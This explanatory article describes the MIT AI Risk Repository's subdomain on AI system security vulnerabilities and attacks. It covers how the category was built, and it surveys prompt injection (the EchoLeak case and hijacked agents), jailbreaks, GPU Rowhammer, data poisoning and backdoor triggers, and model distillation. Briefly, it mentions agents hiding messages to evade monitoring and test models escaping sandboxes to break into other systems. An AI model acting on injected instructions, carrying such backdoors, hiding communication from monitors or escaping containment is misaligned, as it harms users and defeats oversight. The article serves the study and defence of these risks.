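# AI System Security Vulnerabilities and Attacks: Subdomain 2.2 of the MIT AI Risk Repository

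## What the category is and how it was built

The AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that published frameworks attribute to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began it in 2024 with colleagues elsewhere, because people who write about AI risk do not share a vocabulary. Frameworks may use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI risk repository* that this hinders any coordinated response. In the preprint of that paper, *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gave "privacy" as an example of a word that refers to different harms in different frameworks. Only twelve of the 74 documents now in the database define "risk", and their definitions range from the effect of uncertainty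 on objectives to the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

"AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from attackers or protecting everyone else from attackers who have one. Subdomain 2.2, "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", is the repository's heading for risks to the system. Its definition covers exploitable weaknesses in AI systems, the software toolchains developers use to build them, and hardware. Exploiting these weaknesses can result in unauthorised access, leaks of data or private information, or manipulation of the system into unsafe outputs or behaviour. The category includes both vulnerabilities, which are the weaknesses themselves, and attacks, which are attempts to exploit them, so a flaw in a machine-learning library can belong here before anyone has exploited it.

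Subdomain 2.2 is one of 24 subdomains, which are grouped into 7 domains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human–computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The only other subdomain under privacy and security is 2.1, which covers AI systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information. Attackers who use AI as a weapon belong under malicious actors, in a subdomain on cyberattacks and mass harm. That subdomain is 4.2 in the paper but 4.3 on the project's website, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so it is safer to cite it by name.

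This scheme is the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. A second scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, sorts the same risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they occur before or after deployment. Each criterion has an "other" option for unclear cases. Data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, belongs to subdomain 2.2. A typical case has a human cause, is intentional and happens before deployment. The team kept both schemes because it could not merge broad causes, such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake", with narrow hazards, such as noisy training data.

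### The search and the versions

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. A record matched if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, one of "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search returned 17,288 records.

The search terms matter for subdomain 2.2 because they could unintentionally exclude a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning models. The search string did not include "attack", "threat", "vulnerability" or "security". For AI, it included "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" and "AGI", but not "machine learning", the term that much of the research on attacks uses for its subject.

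Two of the authors screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that uses each screening decision to choose which records to show next. They first checked their consistency by screening the same 23 articles, and agreed on 21. The team had marked four papers in advance as essential, but the program ranked one of them several thousand places down the list. The team switched to another model, which placed that paper within the first two records.

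Of the 74 documents, 21 came from database searches, 13 from following citations backwards and forwards, and 40 from experts, including people who had written documents already in the collection. Experts recommended all 31 documents added after the first version. According to Slattery and colleagues, people proposed 44 documents between May 2024 and March 2025, of which 22 met the criteria, and another 78 by December 2025, of which 9 did. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the history by version.

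| Version | Date | Documents added | Documents in total | Risks added (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | 200 |

The rounded additions come to about 1,870, more than the 1,725 risks in the 2026 paper, so the paper's total is the one to cite. Version 4 is the latest version in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's index of its own pages. The Initiative is the wider project around the repository.

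Five of the authors copied the risks from the source documents. Each category or subcategory of risk became one row, called a risk record, with the source's name and description for it and a page number. The team kept the sources' own terms because it was following grounded theory, a social research approach that builds concepts from the material and tries not to impose them on it. Each record in 2.2 therefore reflects how the author of its source understood an attack.

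### The taxonomy it started from

The team sorted the records using best-fit framework synthesis. Carroll and colleagues developed this review method in medical research in 2011, using studies of people's views about taking drugs that might prevent disease. The reviewer picks a published framework that seems close to the purpose and tries to place every item in it. The reviewer then looks for themes among the items that don't fit, adds, renames or rearranges categories to accommodate them, and repeats the coding until the material fits.

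This is much faster than building categories from nothing. But, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the starting framework influences how the material is interpreted, and the finished categories may not match what the original authors meant. The starting framework's omissions are therefore worth examining.

The team used *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as the starting point for the Domain Taxonomy. Their taxonomy was among the most cited and most comprehensive in the review, and they had revised it over several publications. It had six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human–computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The team developed the Causal Taxonomy in the same way, from a 2016 paper by Yampolskiy on how AI might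 become dangerous.

The category closest to security on Weidinger's list was "Information Hazards", which had two entries, one for models that compromise privacy by leaking sensitive information and one for models that compromise "privacy or security" by correctly inferring it. In both, the model reveals the information and the victim is whoever the information concerns. Security came up once more, under malicious uses, where an attacker uses the model to help write code for cyber security threats. Every risk on the list was a harm that a language model could cause to people, society or the environment. The list therefore didn't cover attacks on the model itself, such as poisoning its training data or copying it by querying it and studying its outputs (model extraction).

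This omission was reasonable for a taxonomy of harms, because an attack on a model is a way of causing harm, and that harm can be of almost any kind. This also explains why subdomain 2.2 looks a little out of place. Most of the neighbouring subdomains describe something bad that happens to people, while 2.2 describes a vulnerability and lists several harms that could result from it.

### Three rounds of coding

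The category took shape while the team coded the 777 risks of the first version.

| Stage | Parent heading | Wording for attacks on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's taxonomy | Information Hazards | None |
| After round one (100 risks) | Information & Security | AI system security compromised by vulnerability or attacks |
| After round two (100 more) | Privacy & security | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
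| After round three (the other 577) | Privacy & security | Same label, now with a definition |

In round one, Saeri coded 100 risks against Weidinger's headings and reviewed the results with Slattery. The most common kinds of risk that did not fit were the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and threats to a system's performance and integrity from its vulnerabilities. In their log of changes, the two proposed one additional category for technical and performance problems, but the revised taxonomy split these risks between two categories. Failures and limitations went into a new seventh category, "AI system capability & safety". Vulnerabilities went into the second category, where merging the two old privacy entries left the number 2.2 free.

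Slattery and colleagues put AI failures caused by attacks in a different domain from failures that occur without one, and they give no reason for doing so. This places security beside privacy, which makes some sense because a breach of an AI system often exposes data. But the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart when a source document says only that a model "lacks robustness".

Round two covered another 100 risks and a check of the first 100. By then the coders had read many documents about other kinds of AI, so they rewrote labels that had assumed a language model. The label for 2.2 took its present form in this round, and the new wording widened the category. The round-one wording required that something had compromised the system's security, whereas the present wording includes vulnerabilities themselves. The wider meaning may have been a by-product, since the stated purpose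 of the relabelling was to reach beyond language models.

Saeri coded the remaining 577 risks in round three and presented the result to all the co-authors, who asked for a short definition of every subdomain. The authors who had coded or commented wrote these together. Graham, another author, wrote a longer description of each subdomain from the records in it, and the team used both texts to settle what each heading meant. The longer description of 2.2 cites several sources on attacks on models but only one on toolchains, external tools and hardware: the preprint *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), by Cui and colleagues. If the review had missed that preprint, the definition of 2.2 might well have covered only attacks on models.

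The database has more than doubled since then. The Domain Taxonomy gained a 24th subdomain, on risks from AI systems that interact with one another. The label of subdomain 2.2 did not change.

### Why specialist security taxonomies are missing

The review included only documents that proposed their own structured classification of AI risks that applied across places and industries. The team excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. It also excluded documents about a single category of risk, such as those that covered only types of unfair decision-making.

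The team added that last rule after registering its protocol, the plan of the review, in April 2024. At the same time it added a rule against documents about sources of risk or about how to assess risk. The stated aim was to keep only the most relevant documents. Registration lets readers see when a team changes its rules, and this team reported the change openly. The effect is probably small for most of the taxonomy, but it is large for security, because people who study attacks on AI tend to publish taxonomies that cover only attacks.

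This rule excludes the specialist literature from the review, so the team assembled subdomain 2.2 from the security material in general risk frameworks. It draws on 25 of the 74 documents. The 74 do not include MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems; the lists of leading risks from OWASP, a software-security foundation; or AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

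The list includes AI 600-1, NIST's risk profile for generative AI, and a report on public chatbots called LILAC from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Slattery and colleagues coded no risk from either document to 2.2, but they did code risks to it from IBM's AI Risk Atlas and from the AI Safety Governance Framework by China's national technical committee on cybersecurity.

The rule has not been an absolute bar either. Two documents on the list cover exactly one subdomain each: a 2023 paper by Coghlan and Parker on harm to animals, and a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues on multi-agent risks, whose subject became the 24th subdomain. If Hammond's report qualified because it sorts several kinds of failure (miscoordination, conflict, collusion), a taxonomy of attacks would qualify too, because it sorts several kinds of attack. Had the team included one, AI security might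 now have several subdomains. Instead it has one, which covers everything from a flawed graphics processor to a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

The team adopted the rule because it wanted broad classifications that cut across domains and sectors. The rule is defensible for that purpose, since a few long attack catalogues could have filled the database with rows on security and distorted comparisons between subdomains. Slattery and colleagues advise readers with a specialised need, such as medical diagnostics, to use a taxonomy made for it, and they warn that their own categories need further development for work such as technical risk evaluation. A security team also has a specialised need. It can use 2.2 to mark a risk as concerning the security of an AI system, but it needs a catalogue such as ATLAS to record which technique the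 attacker used.

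## The weaknesses and attacks the category contains

Slattery and colleagues sort the contents of subdomain 2.2 into four groups: toolchains and dependencies, external tools and interfaces, hardware and networks, and direct manipulation of the model. The first three come from a preprint on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. In it, Cui and colleagues divide systems built around LLMs into an input module, the model itself, a toolchain module and an output module. The toolchain module contains software development tools, hardware platforms and external tools, which match the first three groups. So although subdomain 2.2 covers every kind of AI, much of its description is about chatbots as people built them around 2023.

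### Toolchains and dependencies

Anyone who trains or runs a model depends on a lot of code written by other people, including the Python interpreter, a deep learning framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, data preparation software, and usually an automated pipeline that tests and releases new versions. A flaw in any of these is a flaw in the AI system, and an attacker may be able to exploit it without knowing anything about machine learning.

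Cui and colleagues identify many of these flaws by their CVE numbers, which are identifiers in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One in Python (CVE-2022-48564) lets an attacker exhaust a machine's processor and memory. Another, in PyTorch (CVE-2022-45907), may let an attacker run any code. They also cite plug-ins for release pipelines that could expose a developer's code and training data. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker prepares a picture whose content changes when the software shrinks it, so the model processes something that a person looking at the original would not see.

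Slattery and colleagues misstate some of this in their summary. They give GitHub Copilot, Python and OpenCV (an image-processing library) as examples of "automated code-generation tools", but only Copilot is one. Cui and colleagues discuss Copilot under the output module, because programmers who rely on it may put vulnerable code into their own programs. That is a problem with what an AI system writes, whereas the toolchain group is about the software underneath an AI system. Slattery and colleagues also say that toolchain vulnerabilities arise unintentionally, which is true of most bugs but not of the supply-chain attacks that Cui and colleagues mention, in which someone tampers with a component on purpose.

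A recent example is CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. It became public on 2 February 2026. According to AI Security Platform, a site that publishes weekly security news, an attacker without an account could take over a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack combined a bug that leaked information about the server's memory with another in FFmpeg, a video decoder bundled with OpenCV. Versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 of vLLM were vulnerable if they served models that accept video. An operator of vLLM may never have chosen FFmpeg or known it was there. The defences are the same as for any software: knowing which components are running, updating them, and restricting who can reach the server.

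### External tools and interfaces

Language models use external tools to look things up and to act. These include search engines and other companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program call another. Cui and colleagues saw two dangers. The tool may return something false, which the model then repeats, or someone who runs the tool or can edit its output may insert instructions for the model.

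This second danger is prompt injection, a term that Slattery and colleagues do not use in their description. An LLM receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from the material to work on, so the model may follow an instruction in a web page. What the attacker gains depends on what the system can access. Cui and colleagues cite one flaw that could leak users' prompts (CVE-2023-32786) and another that could let an attacker run code on the machine through unchecked input (CVE-2023-29374).

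In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs reported a vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own documents. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* how a single crafted email could make the assistant send confidential data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past both a Microsoft classifier that looks for prompt injections and a safeguard that strips links from the assistant's output.

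TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot can read emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents, and the flaw, EchoLeak, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had fixed it by June 2025, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a major commercial product had this weakness, but not that anyone was harmed by it.

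Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, called EchoLeak a variant of an attack that had already turned up in a dozen products. These products share what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft more dependably than a filter that must recognise every malicious email, but it can also make the product much less useful, as when an email assistant can no longer read email.

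### Hardware and networks

Some attacks target the hardware and networks that AI systems run on. In a side-channel attack, the attacker works out a secret from the physical traces of a computation, such as its timing. Cui and colleagues report that researchers have used side channels on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, to extract a trained model's parameters. These numbers, which the model learned in training, are usually its owner's most valuable asset. Large training runs also spread the work over many servers that constantly exchange updates, and an attacker can disrupt the exchange by sending bursts of traffic at the right moments.

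Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in closely packed rows. If a program activates one row repeatedly, charge leaks from the row beside it, and a 0 there may turn into a 1 or the reverse. The attacker never accesses the row they damage, so ordinary access controls do not stop them.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 gigabytes of memory. The attack is harder on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. NVIDIA does not publish its memory layout, so they had to infer it from small delays. GPU memory also responds slowly, and the chip restores the charge in its rows every 22 milliseconds, which leaves little time for the attack. By running many threads in parallel, they reached about 500,000 row activations in that time, five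 times the rate of a simple version of the attack.

This produced eight bit flips, but one was enough to ruin a model. In tests on five image-recognition models, a single flip cut accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, in one case from 80% to 0.1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The 16-bit number format in these tests uses five bits for the exponent, and flipping the highest of them from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical parameter by 65,536. A value of 0.5 becomes 32,768, which overwhelms the other values in the model's calculations.

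The attacker must be able to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting memory was off. Turning it on is the obvious defence, though it can slow the card and reduces its usable memory. Lin and colleagues left attacks on protected cards for later work and did not report a test on a language model. Slattery and colleagues describe hardware attacks as a danger "during training", which is too narrow, because Lin and colleagues attacked finished models in use.

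In 2026, attacks on GPUs extended to the whole computer. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes an attack in which bit-flips on the GPU gave the attacker control of the machine's main memory. It works only if the IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, is off, as it is by default. Another attack, GPUBreach, takes over the system even with the IOMMU on. Google paid $600 for the GPUBreach report, while serious flaws in its Chrome browser can earn $43,000. The heise online article *GPUBreach* took this as a sign that Google was not very worried.

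### Direct manipulation of the model

Among attacks on the model itself, Slattery and colleagues distinguish adversarial attacks, which deceive, corrupt or copy a model, from instruction-based attacks, which work through prompts. The table gives the five traditional types of model attack that Cui and colleagues list, with their 2024 judgement of whether each works against LLMs.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Against LLMs (2024) | In the description of 2.2 |
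|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Feasible | Yes |
| Poisoning | Tampers with training data | Depends on the scenario | Yes |
| Extraction | Queries a model and trains a copy on its answers | Depends on the scenario | Yes |
| Inference | Works out what the training data contained | Feasible | Mainly under 2.1 |
| Overhead | Sends inputs that waste as much energy as possible | Feasible | No |

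Evasion attacks use adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that satisfies

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a person sees no difference.

A toy classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1 by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A picture of a cat scores 0.6. An attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, which moves the total by at most 0.001. If the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight and raises every pixel that has a negative one, all 1,000 changes reduce the total. It falls by 1.0 to −0.4,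 so the classifier no longer answers "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the method to work.

A word cannot be changed by one per cent, so attackers of language models swap words or characters instead. Cui and colleagues cite studies that found ChatGPT and several other models vulnerable to such swaps.

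Poisoning is possible because developers train language models on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption they would be harder to poison.

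Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish in response to the trigger.

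The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team chose gibberish, a fairly harmless result, because they could measure it during training. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, further with poisoned examples so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. A backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text. The leading commercial models are larger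 than any of these and go through a lot of later training, so the figure of 250 does not apply to them. But the result removes the main reason to think that size protects a model. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* ranks training data as the riskiest of the components it examines, partly because a weakness introduced there can spread to every deployment.

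Extraction exploits the answers that a company has to provide when it sells access to a model, because a rival can use any of them as a training example. Developers call training one model on another's answers distillation, and they routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It becomes an attack when someone distills another company's model against its terms. Cui and colleagues thought that attackers would struggle to copy everything an LLM can do, but could copy its knowledge of a particular field.

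These attacks have since become very large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies targeted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

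Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. By then Anthropic had named seven companies and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

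Anthropic is the injured party, and it uses the campaigns to argue for chip export controls that it already supported. It identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners, which outsiders cannot easily check. It does have official support from the NSA, CISA and FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), these US agencies accused six companies of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and said that distillation made the companies' development much faster and cheaper. That is plausible, but the number of exchanges does not show how much the copies improved.

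The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. Altered answers could harm customers who are wrongly suspected. Anthropic says it is working on countermeasures that would not make the service worse for honest customers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Slattery and colleagues name one instruction-based attack, jailbreaking. Developers train a model to refuse by giving it examples, but users can find wordings that the examples did not cover. Cui and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks that use a single prompt, for instance by setting up a role-play or disguising a word, from those that approach the forbidden subject over several turns. Filters that look for banned words have the same weakness, because people can phrase one request in many ways.

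The repository's source documents differ on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) treats prompt injection as one jailbreaking technique. Cui and colleagues treat them as two kinds of attack, defining a jailbreak as building a scenario that draws out prohibited content and an injection as replacing the system's task with another or making the system reveal its private instructions. They call it an injection whether the text comes from the user or from a web page.

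Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection an attacker works against the user or the operator, usually through something the system reads. The two therefore need different defences. EchoLeak relied on Copilot looking up documents and including a link in its output. Assistants do both routinely, so training Copilot to refuse harmful requests would probably not have prevented the leak. Similarly, a perfect filter for malicious emails would not stop a user from getting the model to do something it should refuse.

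### Agents that read untrusted content

Slattery and colleagues describe external tools as a threat to a system's "trustworthiness and privacy". That covers wrong answers and leaks, the main worries when most people used an LLM by typing a question and reading the reply. The description barely covers agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent follows an injected instruction to delete a file or run a command, it does so with the permissions its user gave it.

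PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists several demonstrations from August 2026. In one group, attackers planted text in the logs and alerts that agents read when they investigate faults. An outsider can often get text into a log by causing an error. The agents changed network settings, ran commands, exposed credentials and passed malicious fixes on to coding agents. In other demonstrations, malicious content in code repositories gave attackers a way to reach secrets held by coding agents. These were laboratory attacks listed by a security vendor with an interest in the subject, but they used the same mechanism as EchoLeak and had more serious consequences.

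The description also treats software libraries as dependencies but does not mention models, although many developers now build on downloaded models. As ekr (2026) points out in *AI security policy*, such a model may behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) fills both gaps. It covers threats to agents, the supply chain of models, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. A hostile server that uses this protocol could get an agent to hand over passwords or source code.

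Nobody knows how to secure agents completely. ekr argues that the problem arises whenever a system takes in text from a third party, which most useful agents do constantly. Until someone solves it, the safest course is to limit what an agent can do after it reads such text, for example by requiring a person to approve each command.

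## How to decide whether a risk belongs, and how to read the counts

The coding rules that Slattery and colleagues used amount to four steps, which anyone can apply to a new risk.

1. Check that the text describes a risk. The team defined an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. A bare heading such as "Governance - Regulation" fails this test because it doesn't explain what could go wrong.
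2. Code the risk as its authors present it. If they don't mention an attacker, the coder should not imagine one.
3. Choose the single most relevant subdomain, even if several fit.
4. Code the entity, intent and timing. If a risk fits two options, such as both before and after deployment, choose "other".

The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 risk records (87%) in the Domain Taxonomy and 1,480 (86%) in the Causal Taxonomy. The rest had too little detail or did not describe a risk.

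Two of the causal terms have special meanings. "Intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, so an AI system can cause a risk intentionally. "Deployment" begins when end users have the product, so a model that only its developers are using is still pre-deployment. Security texts often leave out causal details. For example, one source warns that the complex toolchain behind a language model could expose the model to threats, but it doesn't say who would exploit the toolchain, so the team coded the entity as "other".

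### One code for risks that overlap

The third step is the hardest. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains, but they give each record only one subdomain. In the Causal Taxonomy, the label "other" at least shows that a record was ambiguous or fitted two options. The Domain Taxonomy has no equivalent, so the data omit the second-best subdomain.

Coders flag unclear risks and settle them through discussion with the core research team, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's (2025) report on the December 2024 update. The team describes no other way to settle these cases. Some records have a domain but no subdomain, such as one that PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference* lists under "2.0 > Privacy & Security". PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MIT's data along with other public data on AI security, is a quick way to look up individual records. However,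 the MIT AI Risk Initiative recommends its own pages over copies like this, so it is worth checking a code in the official database before citing it.

Overlap is a particular problem for subdomain 2.2 because an attack on an AI system can lead to almost any of the harms in the other subdomains. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the attack from the harm. It defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. If an attacker defeats a safeguard and the system then harms someone, the defeat is a security failure and the harm is a safety matter.

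Qi and colleagues argue that jailbreaks matter even if, as critics object, a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to use. They say that the safeguard has still failed, and that studying such failures now will help when models can reveal more dangerous information. By the same reasoning, a coder can place a record about getting a model to ignore its safeguards in 2.2 even if the output is of little use, while a record about the offensive text that users then see belongs in 1.2, exposure to toxic content.

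Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" this way. Qi and colleagues cite a security writer who treats AI safety as part of AI security, and safety researchers who put many security problems under safety. A heading with "security" in it therefore isn't enough to place a risk in subdomain 2.2. For example, PromptRiskDB's *Security threats* record covers using AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop weapons, and the team coded it as misuse.

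### The border with privacy

In a membership inference attack, someone queries a model to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model was trained on the files of patients with a certain disease, a positive answer reveals a diagnosis. In their long descriptions of the subdomains, Slattery and colleagues put this attack in 2.1 (privacy) and attacks that extract a model's workings in 2.2. This suggests classifying an attack by what the attacker obtains, with information about people belonging in 2.1 and the model itself in 2.2.

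The short definitions are less clear. The definition of 2.1 includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, which could describe a stolen model. The definition of 2.2 includes "data and privacy breaches", which could describe membership inference.

The team's coding is not consistent either. PromptRiskDB's *Membership inference attack*, taken from IBM's AI Risk Atlas, is coded 2.2, although IBM lists the same attack under privacy in *Membership inference attack risk for AI*. PromptRiskDB's *Inference Attacks*, which comes from Cui and colleagues and includes membership inference, is also in 2.2. But PromptRiskDB's *Privacy Violation*, about attackers who query a model to extract private information, is in 2.1.

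Model extraction also appears in both 2.1 and 2.2. In PromptRiskDB, a record from Marchal and colleagues that deals only with model extraction is in 2.2, while one from Gabriel and colleagues that also covers membership inference is in 2.1. The team could give the second record only one code, so a search of 2.2 for model extraction will miss it. Another 2.2 record in PromptRiskDB is titled *Extraction attack* but describes a different attack, which infers sensitive facts about the people in the training data.

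The trouble arises partly because specialists classify these attacks differently. IAPP's *Privacy attacks on AI systems* explains that NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats membership inference and model extraction as privacy attacks. To classify a new risk, readers should ask what the attacker obtains, since this test follows the long descriptions and is easy to apply. Anyone searching the database for these attacks should look in both subdomains.

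### The borders with robustness, misuse and multi-agent risks

Subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, covers systems that fail when their inputs are unusual. Its long description lists noise, invalid inputs and "adversarial inputs from a malicious attacker" as causes. The description of 2.2 also includes the last of these, the adversarial example. The sensible test is whether the source describes an attacker. The risk that mud on a road sign confuses a self-driving car belongs in 7.3, but the risk that someone designs a sticker to confuse it belongs in 2.2.

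The distinction matters because the likelihood of accidents and attacks must be estimated differently. Qi and colleagues note that a fault which occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Past failure rates are therefore useful for estimating accidents but of little use for attacks. Some cases fall in between, such as people feeding a chatbot strange inputs for fun. Qi and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016, as an example of the harm this can do.

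Despite the overlap in the descriptions, the team seems to have kept these two subdomains apart fairly well. Only about one record in 7.3 (1%) has a human cause and is intentional.

Whether a risk counts as misuse or belongs in 2.2 depends on the target. Using AI to attack a hospital's computers belongs under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, while attacking the hospital's AI system belongs in 2.2. An attacker can do both by using one AI system to find a jailbreak for another. The coder then has to decide whether the source is mainly about the misuse of the first system or the attack on the second.

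In the paper, 4.2 is the cyberattack subdomain, but on the project's main risk page it is fraud. MIT's own pages are also inconsistent, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* numbers fraud 4.3, as the paper does. If 4.2 is copied without its name, it could therefore mean either cyberattacks or fraud.

Subdomain 7.6 covers risks from interacting AI systems, and its definition includes "new security vulnerabilities". Slattery and colleagues say these systems may be safe individually but dangerous together, so the test is whether the weakness would exist with only one agent. A malicious web page that takes over a single agent belongs in 2.2. Agents that hide messages to each other in ordinary text to evade monitoring belong in 7.6. If a hijacked agent passes malicious code to a second agent, the risk would usually go in 2.2, because the attack began with one agent reading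 untrusted text, but 7.6 would be justified if the source were mainly about how the attack spread.

### A risk that covers both sides: NIST's profile

NIST's 2024 risk profile for generative AI includes two risks in its "Information Security" category. The first is attacks that use AI, since generative AI may make hacking, malware and phishing easier. The second is attacks on AI itself, since generative AI may also give attackers more targets, including a system's training data, code and model weights.

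According to PromptRiskDB's *Information Security*, the team coded the record under cyberattacks (4.2), with a human cause, intentional and post-deployment. This is defensible under the rules because the text discusses hacking first and at greater length, so hacking is probably the "most relevant" part. But this coding also leaves the profile with no record in 2.2, and a reader of the paper's table of documents and subdomains could easily conclude that NIST ignores attacks on AI systems.

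NIST had put both risks in one category, so the team recorded them as one entry, and the distinction was lost before anyone chose a code. If the team had split the category, the second risk would have gone into 2.2 with little disagreement. An organisation building its own list of risks should split entries like this one, because the people who protect its model weights are often not the people who deal with phishing.

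A record from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American research and advocacy group, is similar to NIST's. It mentions poisoning a model's training data, but PromptRiskDB files it under fraud and scams. Anyone who wants every record on attacks against AI should search the text of the records for words such as "poisoning" and "weights" as well as filtering by subdomain.

### When the AI system is the attacker

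In 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models under test had escaped weak sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broken into other organisations' systems. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which has 420 signatories, says these incidents may show that developers need to align models better, so that models behave predictably, or that developers neglected ordinary security. The signatories want work on both alignment and security.

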